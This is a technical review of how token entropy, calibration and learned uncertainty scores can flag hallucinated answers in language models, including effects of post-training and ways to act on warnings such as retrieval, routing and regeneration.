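A model may have learned something false. If the only article in its training text about a minor architect gives the wrong birthplace, the model may repeat it with high probability. It may also repeat a common misconception, such as the idea that bats are blind. In both cases the entropy is low because the training text supported the wrong answer.

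Models make other confident errors on questions they can answer correctly. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 8B, which correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal but answered "Arctic fox" when a slightly different prompt told it to be truthful and accurate.

The mix of causes probably varies with how well known the subject is. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, examined 500 wrong answers that Mistral 7B gave with very high probability. The first token of the right answer had a median rank of 6 among the model's candidates on trivia questions, compared with 42 on questions that included many obscure subjects. The model may have learned something about the trivia answers and little or nothing about the others.

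### Errors on questions the model can answer

Simhi and colleagues tested knowledge and certainty separately. They had each model answer every question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling at a temperature of 0.5. They counted the model as knowing the answer if all six answers were right, and as not knowing it if all six were wrong. Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly all six times on 66% of the questions in TriviaQA and 31% of those in Natural Questions, a set of questions from Google searches. Few questions received a mix of right and wrong answers.

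They then asked the same questions again with other prompts, including ordinary requests for help and instructions to be accurate. Depending on the model, prompt and dataset, the models gave wrong answers to 4% to 14% of the questions they had answered correctly six times.

To check the split, Simhi and colleagues adjusted the models' internal activations in the direction that separates right answers from wrong ones. This can't add facts, so it should help only where the model already has the knowledge. The adjustment corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions and 5% to 7% of those on unknown ones. The difference supports the split, although most errors in both groups remained.

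They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the first token, its lead over the second most likely token, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right from wrong answers, using equal numbers of each. Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known questions counted as certain, depending on the model, dataset and measure. Some errors remained at high certainty wherever they put the threshold.

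These percentages cover only hallucinations on questions the model knew. On TriviaQA, Llama got about 5% of its known questions wrong with the ordinary prompts, or about 3% of all questions. Another 31% were questions it never answered correctly. Errors on known questions were therefore about a tenth of all errors, and confident errors on known questions were roughly 1% to 4% of all errors. Confident errors on unknown questions would add to that share.

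The probability that counts as "certain" also differs between models. In the base version of Mistral 7B, about 20% of errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. Since 18% to 40% of its errors counted as certain by this measure, the threshold for certainty was probably not far above 0.5, and may have been lower. In the instruction-tuned version, about 20% of errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

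The confident errors recurred across prompts more than chance would predict. For Llama on Natural Questions, the confident errors under two sets of prompts overlapped by 26%, compared with 5% for random sets of errors of the same size. As expected, methods that withhold an answer when the model is uncertain did much worse on these errors than on errors in general. A probe on the model's activations did nearly as well on them as on the rest.

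### Confabulations and semantic illusions

Kim, Gal and colleagues use a looser test of knowledge in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026). When Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 3 12B answered a question wrongly, they asked the model the same question again with up to 30 paraphrases, several instructions and five decoding settings. If any attempt produced the right answer, they called the error a semantic illusion. The term comes from psychology. When people are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, they often answer "two", even though they know it was Noah's ark.

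When every attempt failed, Kim and colleagues counted the error as a confabulation if the model never expressed doubt. If the model sometimes said it was unsure, they counted the case as expressed uncertainty rather than a hallucination.

One right answer is much weaker evidence of knowledge than the six out of six that Simhi and colleagues required. For the median semantic illusion, Gemma answered correctly on only 17% of the paraphrases and Llama on 13%, so some of those right answers may have been lucky guesses.

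The table gives each type's share of the errors and the average share that seven uncertainty-based detectors missed. One version of the test added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know".

| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of errors, no invitation | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Missed by the detectors | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| Share of errors, with invitation | 4% | 64% | 32% |
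| Missed by the detectors | 50% | 36% | 31% |

The detectors were best at finding the least dangerous errors, those in answers where the model had already signalled doubt. Without the invitation, they missed confabulations about as often as semantic illusions, although Kim and colleagues call confabulations a blind spot. With the invitation, they missed half of the confabulations, but these were only 4% of the errors, and results varied widely between detectors.

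Detectors that use internal activations found confabulations more often than semantic illusions, while those that use the model's stated confidence were worst at finding confabulations. Methods that compare several sampled answers were best at correcting semantic illusions. Across the seven detectors, the associated correction methods fixed about 30% of the flagged semantic illusions and 4% or less of the flagged confabulations. Rephrasing the question is therefore an easy check for some errors, but confabulations usually require outside evidence.

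"Confident" here means that the model stated the answer without hedging. A model can do that even when its next-token probability is spread over many tokens, so these results don't show how often token entropy would miss each type.

### How post-training narrows the distribution

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Each step raises the probability of the token in the example and lowers that of all the others. Pretraining works the same way, but its text is far more varied, which probably keeps the probability spread over more tokens.

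Many developers then use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Its loss is:

loss = −ln σ(β · Δ)

Here σ is the logistic function, β is a constant, and Δ is how much training has widened the gap in log-probability between the preferred and the rejected answer. The loss keeps falling as Δ grows, so there is always some pressure to widen the gap. Huang and colleagues argue that this drives models towards extreme probabilities even on facts they never learned. But the pressure is proportional to σ(−β · Δ), which falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.018 once β · Δ reaches 4, so extreme gaps would take a lot of training.

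Huang and colleagues traced the effect through Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose developers published the model from every training stage. The model from each stage answered 22,267 factual questions with greedy decoding. They call an answer confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities is at least 0.95, equivalent to a perplexity of at most about 1.05.

| Stage | Entropy at first token (nats) | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that are wrong |
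|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.63 | 6.5% | 0.28% | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.82 | 13.3% | 1.16% | 8% |
| DPO | 2.15 | 21.3% | 2.79% | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.94 | 24.6% | 3.83% | 13% |

Confident errors became almost 14 times as common, while confident right answers nearly quadrupled, so a confident answer was roughly three times as likely to be wrong.

Entropy also fell after fine-tuning when answers were longer. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) measured average token entropy in answers of up to 100 tokens from three versions of Mistral 7B. The average was 1.18 nats for the base model, 1.06 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.78 after DPO.

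### Five models before and after post-training

Huang and colleagues also compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of five open models on the same TriviaQA and PopQA questions. They sorted the answers into four categories: confident and right, confident and wrong, less confident and right, and less confident and wrong.

They also report expected calibration error, which is computed by sorting the answers into ten bins by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by bin size. A value of 0.40 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 40 percentage points on average.

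| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, tuned | Growth | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 1,366 | 14.1× | 0.097 | 0.378 |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 | 1,768 | 35.4× | 0.042 | 0.400 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 15.7× | 0.018 | 0.262 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 10.0× | 0.017 | 0.264 |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 | 2,061 | 19.8× | 0.066 | 0.371 |

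The base models got 3% to 4% of their confident answers wrong, and the tuned models got 11% to 26% wrong. Two annotators checked 500 confident errors and found that 493 were real, so overly strict marking can't explain the increase.

Most errors were still not confident by this definition. In the tuned models, only 5% to 16% of wrong answers reached 0.95. The answers were also short responses to direct questions rather than long text.

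The exact multiples are uncertain because the paper's results agree on the direction of the change but not on its size. In a separate test of answer format, the growth for Qwen3 8B was 10-fold instead of 35-fold. The results also conflict on accuracy, which falls after tuning in the main comparison but rises in the breakdown by dataset.

### How much comes from the answer format?

Instruction-tuned models normally receive questions inside a chat template, a set of markers that separate the user's text from the model's. Huang and colleagues removed the template to test whether it caused the overconfidence.

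| Confident errors | Base model | Tuned, chat template | Tuned, no template | Share of the increase that disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 49% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 85% |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 66% |

They conclude that the changed weights account for most of the effect, because even without the template, the tuned models made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models. But removing the template eliminated about half or more of the increase in the number of confident errors.

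The remaining difference is not purely due to the weights either. The base models' prompt included two example questions with answers and an instruction to answer with only a name, while the tuned models without a template received just the question. A cleaner test would give both versions the same examples. A different prompt format can change the number of confident errors several-fold in the same model, which matters for a warning system.

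### Calibration and ranking

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.7 are correct. AUROC measures only ranking, which is whether wrong answers get lower confidence than right ones. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out that a model with a confidence of 0.7 for every answer is perfectly calibrated if 70% are right, although its confidence can't show which answers are wrong.

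Suppose a model correctly answers 90 of 100 easy questions and 50 of 100 hard ones. The table compares three ways of assigning confidence to these 200 answers, with a detector that flags any answer whose confidence is below 0.8.

| Confidence on easy / hard questions | Calibration error | AUROC | Flags | Errors caught (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 / 0.50 | 0 | 0.74 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.99 / 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0 | 0 |
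| 0.70 / 0.70 | 0 | 0.50 | 200 | 60 |

In the second row, the detector no longer works, but the ranking is intact, so moving the threshold to 0.97 would restore the results of the first row. In the third row, calibration is perfect, but no threshold can separate right from wrong answers.

Post-training seems to have damaged calibration much more than ranking in the five pairs. Huang and colleagues don't report an AUROC across all their answers, but we can estimate it from the four categories if we assume that confidence follows the normal model used earlier. The estimates are 0.84 to 0.89 for the base models and 0.79 to 0.88 for the tuned ones. From base to tuned model, the estimate fell in three pairs and rose in two. These estimates are rough because they use a single threshold for each model.

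Even among confident answers, entropy can separate right from wrong to some extent. Huang and colleagues took 500 right and 500 wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95 from each of two tuned models. Entropy had an AUROC of 0.69 for Mistral 7B and 0.73 for Qwen3 8B. Agreement among ten sampled answers was close to guessing, at 0.54 and 0.52, because the models usually repeated the same wrong answer. Discarding the least certain fifth of Mistral's confident answers raised accuracy only modestly, from 74.6% to 77.7%.

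### Misconceptions and mathematics

Liu tested Qwen3-14B on TruthfulQA, a set of 790 questions that target common misconceptions. Another model judged the answers, and average token entropy had an AUROC of 0.60. On 500 grade-school mathematics problems, the highest token entropy had an AUROC of 0.72.

The gap between right and wrong answers was 0.81 standard deviations on mathematics and 0.36 in the TruthfulQA analysis that gave the AUROC of 0.60, so the effect on mathematics was a little over twice as large. Liu describes it as ten times as large, but that compares 0.81 with a gap of 0.07 from a different analysis of TruthfulQA, in which the AUROC was only 0.52.

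Even that advantage may have little to do with uncertainty. Solution length alone had an AUROC of 0.85 on the mathematics problems, and adding entropy raised it by only 0.002. On TruthfulQA, length was nearly useless, but entropy still had some value.

In half of the 24 TruthfulQA categories that Liu analysed, wrong answers had lower entropy than right ones. We would expect this where a model has learned a misconception well. Chance would also produce this result, since the categories averaged about 14 questions each and the signal was weak overall. The direction was the same across models in only 43% of categories, so a reversal in one model isn't enough reason to reverse the signal for that topic in another.

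#### When every sample gives the same answer

Post-training can also remove the variation between answers that semantic entropy measures. On 200 of the questions, the tuned version of Qwen3-14B gave ten similar answers 28.5% of the time, compared with 1% for the base version. Semantic entropy is always zero on such questions, while token entropy still had an AUROC of 0.60 across the full question set. The effect was much smaller for tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B (5.5%) and Mistral 7B (1%). It also shrank in longer text. In a test with 50 questions, raising the limit from 40 to 200 tokens cut the share from 32% to 8%.

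#### What recalibration repaired

Liu then applied Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve that turns each entropy into a probability of error. This reduced the calibration error from 0.182 to 0.021. The curve doesn't change the order of the answers, so the AUROC would still be about 0.60.

Recalibration lowered the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, from 0.285 to 0.247. That is only slightly better than the 0.248 that would result from giving every answer a 45.4% chance of error, the share of answers the judge marked as wrong.

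### What reinforcement learning does to right and wrong answers

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with a method that rewards correct final answers. Before training, the model usually gave higher probability to the tokens of correct solutions than to those of incorrect ones. After training, both probabilities were higher and closer together.

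A smaller gap makes errors harder to find only if the scores vary as much as before. If the gap and the standard deviation both halve, the AUROC stays the same. Jin and colleagues plot the distributions for this one model but report no AUROC, so the scores probably rank errors less well, but by an unknown amount.

A small reward for entropy during training reduced the overconfidence, and a penalty for entropy made it worse. Two models with the same size and architecture could therefore need different thresholds for flagging errors. Entropy also fell more on prompts like those in the training data than on others, so a threshold that suits mathematics may not suit prose from the same model.

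### Drift as the text grows longer

The normal level of entropy can change even within one output. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) had base models continue Wikipedia articles, stories and computer programs for up to 1,024 tokens. The models' entropy rose steadily as they generated text, while their average surprisal at the same positions in human-written text stayed flat or fell slightly.

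The likely cause is that small mistakes accumulate. After a model writes an unusual token, it has to predict what follows from text unlike anything in its training. Larger models had nearly the same problem in prose. The trend that Cao and colleagues fitted implies that a tenfold increase in model size would reduce the mismatch by only about 11% in prose, but by about half in code.

Suppose correct text averages 1.0 bits at the start of a story and 1.3 bits near the end, with a standard deviation of 0.4 bits throughout. A threshold that flags 10% of correct passages at the start would flag 30% near the end. This drift can also make errors look different from the whole-text baseline when only their position differs, because a contradiction usually comes later than the fact it contradicts.

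A chatbot may drift less, or in the other direction. Truncated sampling removes many of the unusual tokens, and Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning lowers entropy, making it too low in the largest models. The matched controls described earlier, taken from about the same place in the text, would guard against drift in either direction.

### Moving a threshold to another model

The table shows the results of applying a fixed threshold, which flags every answer with a confidence below 0.95, to the answers that Huang and colleagues collected.

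| Model | Errors flagged, base | Right answers flagged, base | Errors flagged, tuned | Right answers flagged, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 99% | 80% | 89% | 55% |
| Qwen3 8B | 99.6% | 82% | 87% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.6% | 89% | 95% | 51% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 99% | 87% | 95% | 55% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% | 75% | 84% | 30% |

The same cutoff gives a false-positive rate of 89% for one model and 30% for another. Entropy thresholds have the same problem. In Liu's three versions of Mistral, the base model's average entropy was 2.2 standard deviations above the DPO model's. A threshold set at the base model's average would flag about half of the base model's answers and, if the scores are roughly normal, about 1% of the DPO model's.

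Uncertainty is not reliably a better signal of errors in larger models. Simhi and colleagues found slightly higher certainty in the errors of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model than in those of a 9-billion one. In Liu's comparison of sizes, the AUROC of entropy on TruthfulQA was 0.62 for a 3B Llama model, 0.54 for a 4B Qwen model and 0.49 for a 14B Qwen model. The best result came from a different model family, however, so size may not explain the difference.

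Changing the temperature can also shift the scale of the scores, as described earlier. How well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones can also depend on the task. For example, Llama 3.1 8B's entropy separated them much better on filtered trivia than on medical questions.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked developers' technical reports or model cards for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that none reported calibration. A builder who changes the model therefore has to measure the scores again on the new model's text. Unlabelled text is enough to show whether the scores have shifted overall, but checking whether errors still score higher than correct text requires text with the errors marked.

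## Setting a threshold and acting on a warning

A builder with labelled text from the right model still has to decide what to flag, how to score it, how many false alarms to accept and what to do about each flag. These choices depend on one another. For example, a system that looks up doubtful facts has to flag the specific name or date to check, while one that decides whether to search for documents only needs a score for the whole answer.

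### Choosing the unit

Suppose a model writes a 5,000-token answer and a program flags every token above some entropy threshold. If the false-positive rate is 1% and nearly all the tokens are correct, the program will raise about 50 false alarms. The table shows how many false alarms the same 1% rate produces with other units of text, assuming that the answer contains 250 names and numbers of three tokens each.

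| Unit | Items in the answer | False alarms | Correct tokens flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any token | 5,000 | 50 | 50 |
| Token in a name or number | 750 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Whole name or number | 250 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 20-token window | 250 | 2.5 | 50 |
| 100-token window | 50 | 0.5 | 50 |

Windows reduce the number of alarms but not the amount of correct text someone has to reread. Limiting warnings to names and numbers reduces both but misses errors in other words, such as "emerald" for Dorian's blue eyes.

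Each row needs its own threshold. If a threshold flags 1% of tokens and the builder flags every 20-token window that contains one of them, about 18% of windows will trigger an alarm, or 46 in this answer, assuming tokens are independent. The same threshold will probably flag more than 1% of names, because names tend to have higher entropy than commas and articles.

### Choosing the pooling

The best way to combine token scores depends on how errors raise entropy. The table compares the mean and the maximum over a 20-token window, assuming that token entropies are independent and normally distributed.

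| Effect of the error | AUROC of the mean | AUROC of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Raises one token by 3 standard deviations | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Raises every token by 0.3 standard deviations | 0.83 | 0.66 |

The maximum is better for detecting an isolated spike, like the one at the start of a false fact, while the mean is better when uncertainty rises slightly across the whole passage.

Mathematics solutions seem closer to the second case. In *REWIND*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 20 solutions to each MATH-500 problem at a temperature of 1. Mean entropy separated wrong solutions from right ones with an AUROC of 0.746, compared with 0.724 for the largest rise in entropy between neighbouring tokens and 0.677 for peak entropy. In generated code, by contrast, peak entropy usually did better than mean entropy.

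Averaging only the highest scores is a compromise between averaging all of them and taking the maximum. Shapiro and colleagues averaged their detector's outputs over the 15% of positions where its internal response was strongest. This scored 1.8 points better than averaging over all positions and 2.4 points better than taking the maximum. Any share from 5% to 50% worked about equally well. They pooled the outputs of a trained network, so raw entropies may behave differently, but all three methods are easy to compare on labelled text.

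### Setting and testing the threshold

The threshold depends on how many false alarms users will accept. If they will accept two in a 5,000-token answer with 250 names and numbers, the false-positive rate can be 0.8%. The developer labels the names and numbers in held-out output as correct or incorrect, using output from the same model with the same prompt format and sampling settings, and sets the threshold at the score that 0.8% of the correct items exceed.

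Measuring such a low rate takes a lot of text. With 1,000 correct items, a threshold that flags 1% of them depends on the ten highest scores, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.6%. If the items come from only a few documents, the uncertainty is greater.

A threshold tuned on a mixture of tasks can fail badly on individual tasks. Shapiro and colleagues chose one threshold for each simple score, such as average entropy or perplexity, on a mixed validation set and applied it to ten kinds of task. They measured macro-F1, the average of one F1 for finding hallucinated answers and another for finding correct ones. On eight of the ten tasks, average entropy had exactly the macro-F1 that flagging every answer would give. The same was true of perplexity on five tasks.

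The final test should use new prompts, because choosing the best of many thresholds makes results on the development data look too good. The prompts should cover new questions or topics rather than produce more answers to old ones. For this reason, Moslonka and colleagues kept all answers to the same question together, in either the training data or the test data.

The builder has to repeat the procedure after any change to the model, the prompt format or the sampling settings, and should also repeat it if the share of flagged items suddenly jumps.

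### The Calibrated Entropy Score

Raw entropies are hard to compare between models. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, convert them to percentiles. They collect the token entropies from a model's correct answers and define F₀(x) as the share that are no higher than x. The Calibrated Entropy Score (CES) is then:

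CES = √[F₀(mean entropy) · F₀(highest entropy)]

If an answer's mean token entropy is higher than that of 80% of the tokens in correct answers, and its highest token entropy is higher than that of 98% of them, its score is √(0.80 · 0.98) = 0.89. A higher score means the answer is more suspicious.

#### The guarantee

The method comes with a mathematical limit on false alarms. If the threshold corresponds to a mean entropy g nats above the average for correct answers, then:

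false-positive rate ≤ exp[−2 · m · g² / (ln d)²]

Here m is the number of tokens in the answer and d is the number of candidates at each position. Suppose g is 0.1 nats. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, the limit for a 5,000-token answer is 49%. If entropy is calculated from only the top 20 candidates, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to 1, the limit falls to about 0.001%. For a 100-token answer, it is 80% even with 20 candidates. The real rate may be much lower, but the guarantee is weak for short answers.

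The proof assumes that all token entropies in correct answers of a given length are independent draws from one distribution. Villani and colleagues tested independence on 18,705 answers. The median correlation between neighbouring entropies was 0.06, which would reduce the effective number of tokens by only 11%. But the correlation was stronger than 0.3 in 16% of the answers.

The assumption of a single distribution is a bigger problem for long text. If one correct story averages 1.0 bits and another averages 1.6 bits because of its genre, a threshold at 1.3 bits will flag the second story. This false alarm becomes more certain as the story gets longer, whereas under the guarantee it should become less likely. Measuring correlations within each answer can't reveal such differences between documents.

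The highest entropy also stops being useful as an answer gets longer. Under the same assumptions, the expected value of F₀ at the maximum is m/(m + 1) for an answer of m tokens, which is 0.95 for 20 tokens and 0.9998 for 5,000. In a long answer, CES therefore ranks text almost exactly as mean entropy does.

#### The results

Villani and colleagues tested CES on ten models and eight sets of questions, with 500 answers for each combination and a limit of 128 or 256 tokens per answer. The median AUROC was 0.653 for CES and 0.652 for both perplexity and average entropy. They tested only short answers and left long text for later work.

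The tiny advantage is itself uncertain, because the researchers used the same answers to build the reference distribution and to measure the AUROC, and their formula was the best of 44 they compared on the same data. For at least eight of the ten models, perplexity and average entropy have identical AUROCs to three decimals on every dataset, which suggests that the program calculated both from the same quantity.

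The percentile scale could still make thresholds easier to choose. A version of CES that built its reference from all answers, right and wrong, did as well as the version that used labels. But AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it can't show whether one CES threshold works for several models.

### Learning which probabilities matter

Moslonka and colleagues start with the entropy production rate, their name for the average token entropy calculated from the top candidates, and then learn how much weight to give each candidate. The kth most likely token contributes −pₖ · log₂ pₖ to the entropy, and the detector uses the average and maximum of that contribution over the answer. With 15 candidates, it has to learn only 31 numbers, which is feasible with a few hundred or a few thousand labelled answers.

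They trained the weights on TriviaQA and then applied them to two other tasks. In the table's last column, the detector had to recognise answers that a model wrote without the relevant pages of a financial report. The ranges cover four models.

| AUROC | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | Missing pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy production rate | 0.75–0.81 | 0.63–0.68 | 0.73–0.91 |
| Learned weights | 0.82–0.86 | 0.65–0.73 | 0.82–0.94 |
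| *SelfCheckGPT*, ten extra answers | 0.70–0.81 | 0.59–0.66 | 0.64–0.80 |

The learned weights improved on plain entropy for every model and task, though only slightly for some models on WebQuestions. The high values in the last column come from just 50 questions about a single report.

The detector can also score each token as the model writes it. Groups of at least three annotators found 78% of the token-level results acceptable, but nobody tested these scores against marked errors. All the answers were relatively short, and Moslonka and colleagues warn that the signal may be less distinct in long output. They also warn that uncertainty about style can cause false alarms, especially at the start of an answer.

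### Reading log-probabilities as a time series

HALT, a detector by Shapiro and colleagues, uses the order of the tokens, which an average discards. At each position, it takes the log-probabilities of the chosen token and 19 alternatives, along with five summaries such as entropy and the chosen token's rank. A recurrent network with 5 million parameters processes this sequence in both directions and outputs a single probability that the answer contains a hallucination.

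Shapiro and colleagues trained HALT on about 60,000 labelled answers. Across the ten kinds of task, its macro-F1 was 0.670, compared with at most 0.430 for classifiers that used only summary statistics. A version that processed the answer only from start to end, as a live warning would have to, scored 0.600.

The gap between HALT and the summary statistics probably makes token order look more useful than it is. Random guessing would score 0.507, so the classifiers that scored 0.430 or less may have had unsuitable thresholds as well as a weak signal. HALT's AUROC of 0.72 is a better measure of how well it ranks answers. Answer length alone had an AUROC of 0.56, so length doesn't explain most of the result.

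Test answers averaged between 28 and 246 words, depending on the task. Some are longer than typical trivia answers, but they are much shorter than a 5,000-token text. Fan and colleagues report that methods based on token probabilities become less effective as answers get longer, so the results may not hold for long texts. HALT also doesn't locate the error within the answer.

A HALT detector is also specific to the model whose probabilities it was trained on. When Shapiro and colleagues applied their detector trained on Llama 3.1 8B to probabilities from Qwen 2.5 7B, its macro-F1 fell to 0.540. Training a new detector takes less than half an hour on one graphics processor, but it also requires running the labelled answers through the new model.

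### Retrieving evidence

The mildest response to a warning is to give the model more information. *L-RAG* (2026) describes a system that averages entropy over the first few tokens of an answer. If the average is above a threshold, the system retrieves more text and starts the answer again. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) supports this approach on two sets of questions. Raising its threshold let more uncertain answers stand without retrieval, and the accuracy of those answers steadily fell.

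Retrieval causes a delay, so *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) proposes starting it early. A small network uses the model's internal activations across 16 tokens to predict whether entropy will soon cross the threshold. This could give a system several tokens' notice of high entropy, but the network doesn't predict errors directly.

Skipping retrieval saves time but can leave out evidence that the model needs. Das and Roy's *Look Before You Leap*, unrelated to the paper of the same title discussed earlier, describes a retrieval controller that uses entropy, the gap between the top two candidates and short descriptions of the available documents. It added 12 milliseconds per question, compared with 450 for always retrieving. The controller obtained the necessary context for 99% of questions about code, compared with 100% for always retrieving, but for only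 68% of questions that required combining several facts, compared with 88%.

#### Sending uncertain questions to a more expensive model

*Beyond the Context Window* uses entropy to choose between two ways of answering questions about long documents. A model first answers from a few retrieved passages. If average entropy over the first 30 tokens exceeds 1.2, the system discards the answer and gives the full documents to a more expensive model. The researchers chose this threshold by trying values from 0.5 to 2.5 on 500 development questions and weighing accuracy against cost.

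| | LongBench v2 | Infinity-Bench | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passages only | 41.2% | 36.8% | not reported |
| Entropy-based choice | 56.9% | 51.4% | $0.024 |
| Full documents always | 58.4% | 52.1% | $0.082 |

The system sent 18.2% of questions to the expensive model, which seems too few to explain an accuracy gain of about 15 points. At least 80% of those questions would have to change from wrong to right, yet the expensive model answered only 52% to 58% of all questions correctly. The 18.2% may not include questions that a separate classifier sent straight to that model.

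#### Is the correlation really 0.85?

The same study reports a correlation of 0.85 between entropy and hallucination rate in 2,000 answers. That is very high if each answer is labelled as either hallucinated or not. As described earlier, the rate was 6% among the lowest-entropy answers and 72% among the highest-entropy ones. Even if every answer belonged to one of these two groups, and the rate was constant within each, the correlation could not exceed 0.69. If entropies were spread evenly from 0 to 2.4 and the hallucination rate rose in a straight line between the groups, the correlation would be about 0.5.

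Binning could explain the discrepancy. The study's plot shows the average hallucination rate in each range of entropy, with a fitted line labelled 0.85. Averaging removes the scatter of individual answers, so a weak relationship can look strong. In the straight-line example, the correlation between a dozen averages would be close to 1.

However, the confidence interval runs from 0.83 to 0.87, about the width we would expect from 2,000 separate answers rather than a dozen averages. Using a graded hallucination score instead of a yes-or-no label could also allow a higher correlation. The paper doesn't give enough detail to decide between these explanations.

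The choice of questions probably raised the correlation too, because the researchers included misleading documents designed to produce high entropy. Suppose half the questions have such documents, with high entropy and a hallucination rate of 72%, while the rest have low entropy and a rate of 6%. Entropy and hallucination could then have an overall correlation of 0.68, even if they were uncorrelated within each half. Of 100 high-entropy failures the researchers inspected, 67 came from a retrieved passage that was related to the question but contradicted the facts. The correlation should be weaker in a system that seldom retrieves misleading passages.

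### Checking the claim

A flagged claim can go to a second check, such as a web search. The table compares checking every claim with checking only flagged ones in a 250-claim answer. It assumes that the second check always detects an error, and that entropy flags 30% of wrong claims and 10% of correct ones, as Obeso and colleagues found for names and dates.

| Claims that are wrong | Claims checked | Errors found | Checks per error found |
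|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | all 250 | 37.5 | 6.7 |
| 15% | 32.5 flagged | 11.3 | 2.9 |
| 1% | all 250 | 2.5 | 100 |
| 1% | 25.5 flagged | 0.75 | 34 |

Flagging cuts the number of checks by almost 90% but misses 70% of the errors. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many checks it is worth making to catch one error. When 15% of claims are wrong, one in every 8.3 unflagged claims is an error, so if catching an error is worth more than 8.3 checks, every claim is worth checking. If it is worth fewer than 2.9 checks, even the flagged claims aren't worth checking. Entropy helps decide which claims to check only between those limits. With an error rate of 1%, the limits are 34 and 128 checks.

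The signal takes almost no time to compute. Moslonka and colleagues needed about 80 microseconds to score an answer, compared with at least ten seconds for *SelfCheckGPT*, which generates additional answers. Thorough checking can use far more tokens than writing the text. Fan and colleagues asked separate questions about each claim, which used almost 200 times as many tokens as the original answers.

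Asking the model whether its own answer is right is a second check that takes much less compute, but how well it works depends on the model. In tests by Villani and colleagues, this method had a higher AUROC than CES on seven of eight datasets for GPT-4o mini, but a lower AUROC on seven of eight for Llama 2 13B.

### Going back and regenerating

REWIND, the system by Ding and colleagues, uses entropy to decide where to restart a solution. The idea is based on a comparison of right and wrong solutions that the model wrote for the same 463 problems. Average entropy was higher in the wrong solutions for 88% of these problems, and the mean increase was 112%. Problem difficulty can't explain the difference, because each comparison was between solutions to the same problem. Wrong solutions also had higher entropy on problems that the model usually got right, where another attempt is most likely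 to succeed.

To choose a restart point, REWIND finds the token with the highest entropy and looks for the largest rise in entropy at that token or in the five before it. It then moves back to just after a punctuation mark or line break, if there is one within ten tokens, and regenerates the rest of the solution. Finally, it compares the model's probabilities for the old and new versions and tends to keep the more probable one.

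Ding and colleagues added REWIND to a method that already restarts solutions at random points. The method generates a solution in up to 16 blocks and tries ten random restarts in each. REWIND adds one guided restart per block, and the table compares this choice with other ways of choosing the extra restart.

| Extra restart in each block | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| None | 72.6% |
| After a random punctuation mark | 73.2% |
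| At the entropy peak | 74.2% |
| At a random point near the peak | 75.2% |
| At the largest rise near the peak (REWIND) | 77.6% |

All the extra restarts in the table use the same alignment with punctuation. REWIND's 4.4-point advantage over a random punctuation mark is good evidence that entropy helps to choose a restart point. Its 2.4-point advantage over a random point near the peak is less certain, because REWIND's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.6 points between runs. Accuracy also depended on the settings, falling to 74.0% when the researchers allowed more kinds of punctuation and to 73.6% when they searched further back.

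Compared with random restarts alone, REWIND corrected about a third of the wrong answers (an average of 46 per run) and spoiled about 6% of the right ones (21 per run). Some answers would change in each direction between any two runs, so the net gain of 25 is more meaningful than either count.

REWIND also had the highest accuracy in all 15 combinations of three models and five test sets, by margins of 0.5 to 10 percentage points over random restarts. The largest margin, on a competition with 30 problems, amounts to three more correct answers. On a set of programming problems, the gains were 2.4 and 3.7 points for the two models tested.

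The whole procedure generates 9.26 times as many tokens as a single solution, compared with 8.84 times for random restarts alone. Most of the tokens therefore come from random restarts, the method REWIND builds on. These figures leave out the computation needed to measure entropy without generating text.

REWIND tries a guided restart in every active block, whether or not entropy is unusually high, so it doesn't test an alarm threshold. The results show that entropy can help choose a useful place to restart. They don't show that it finds the error, because the test sets have no labels for the first wrong token.

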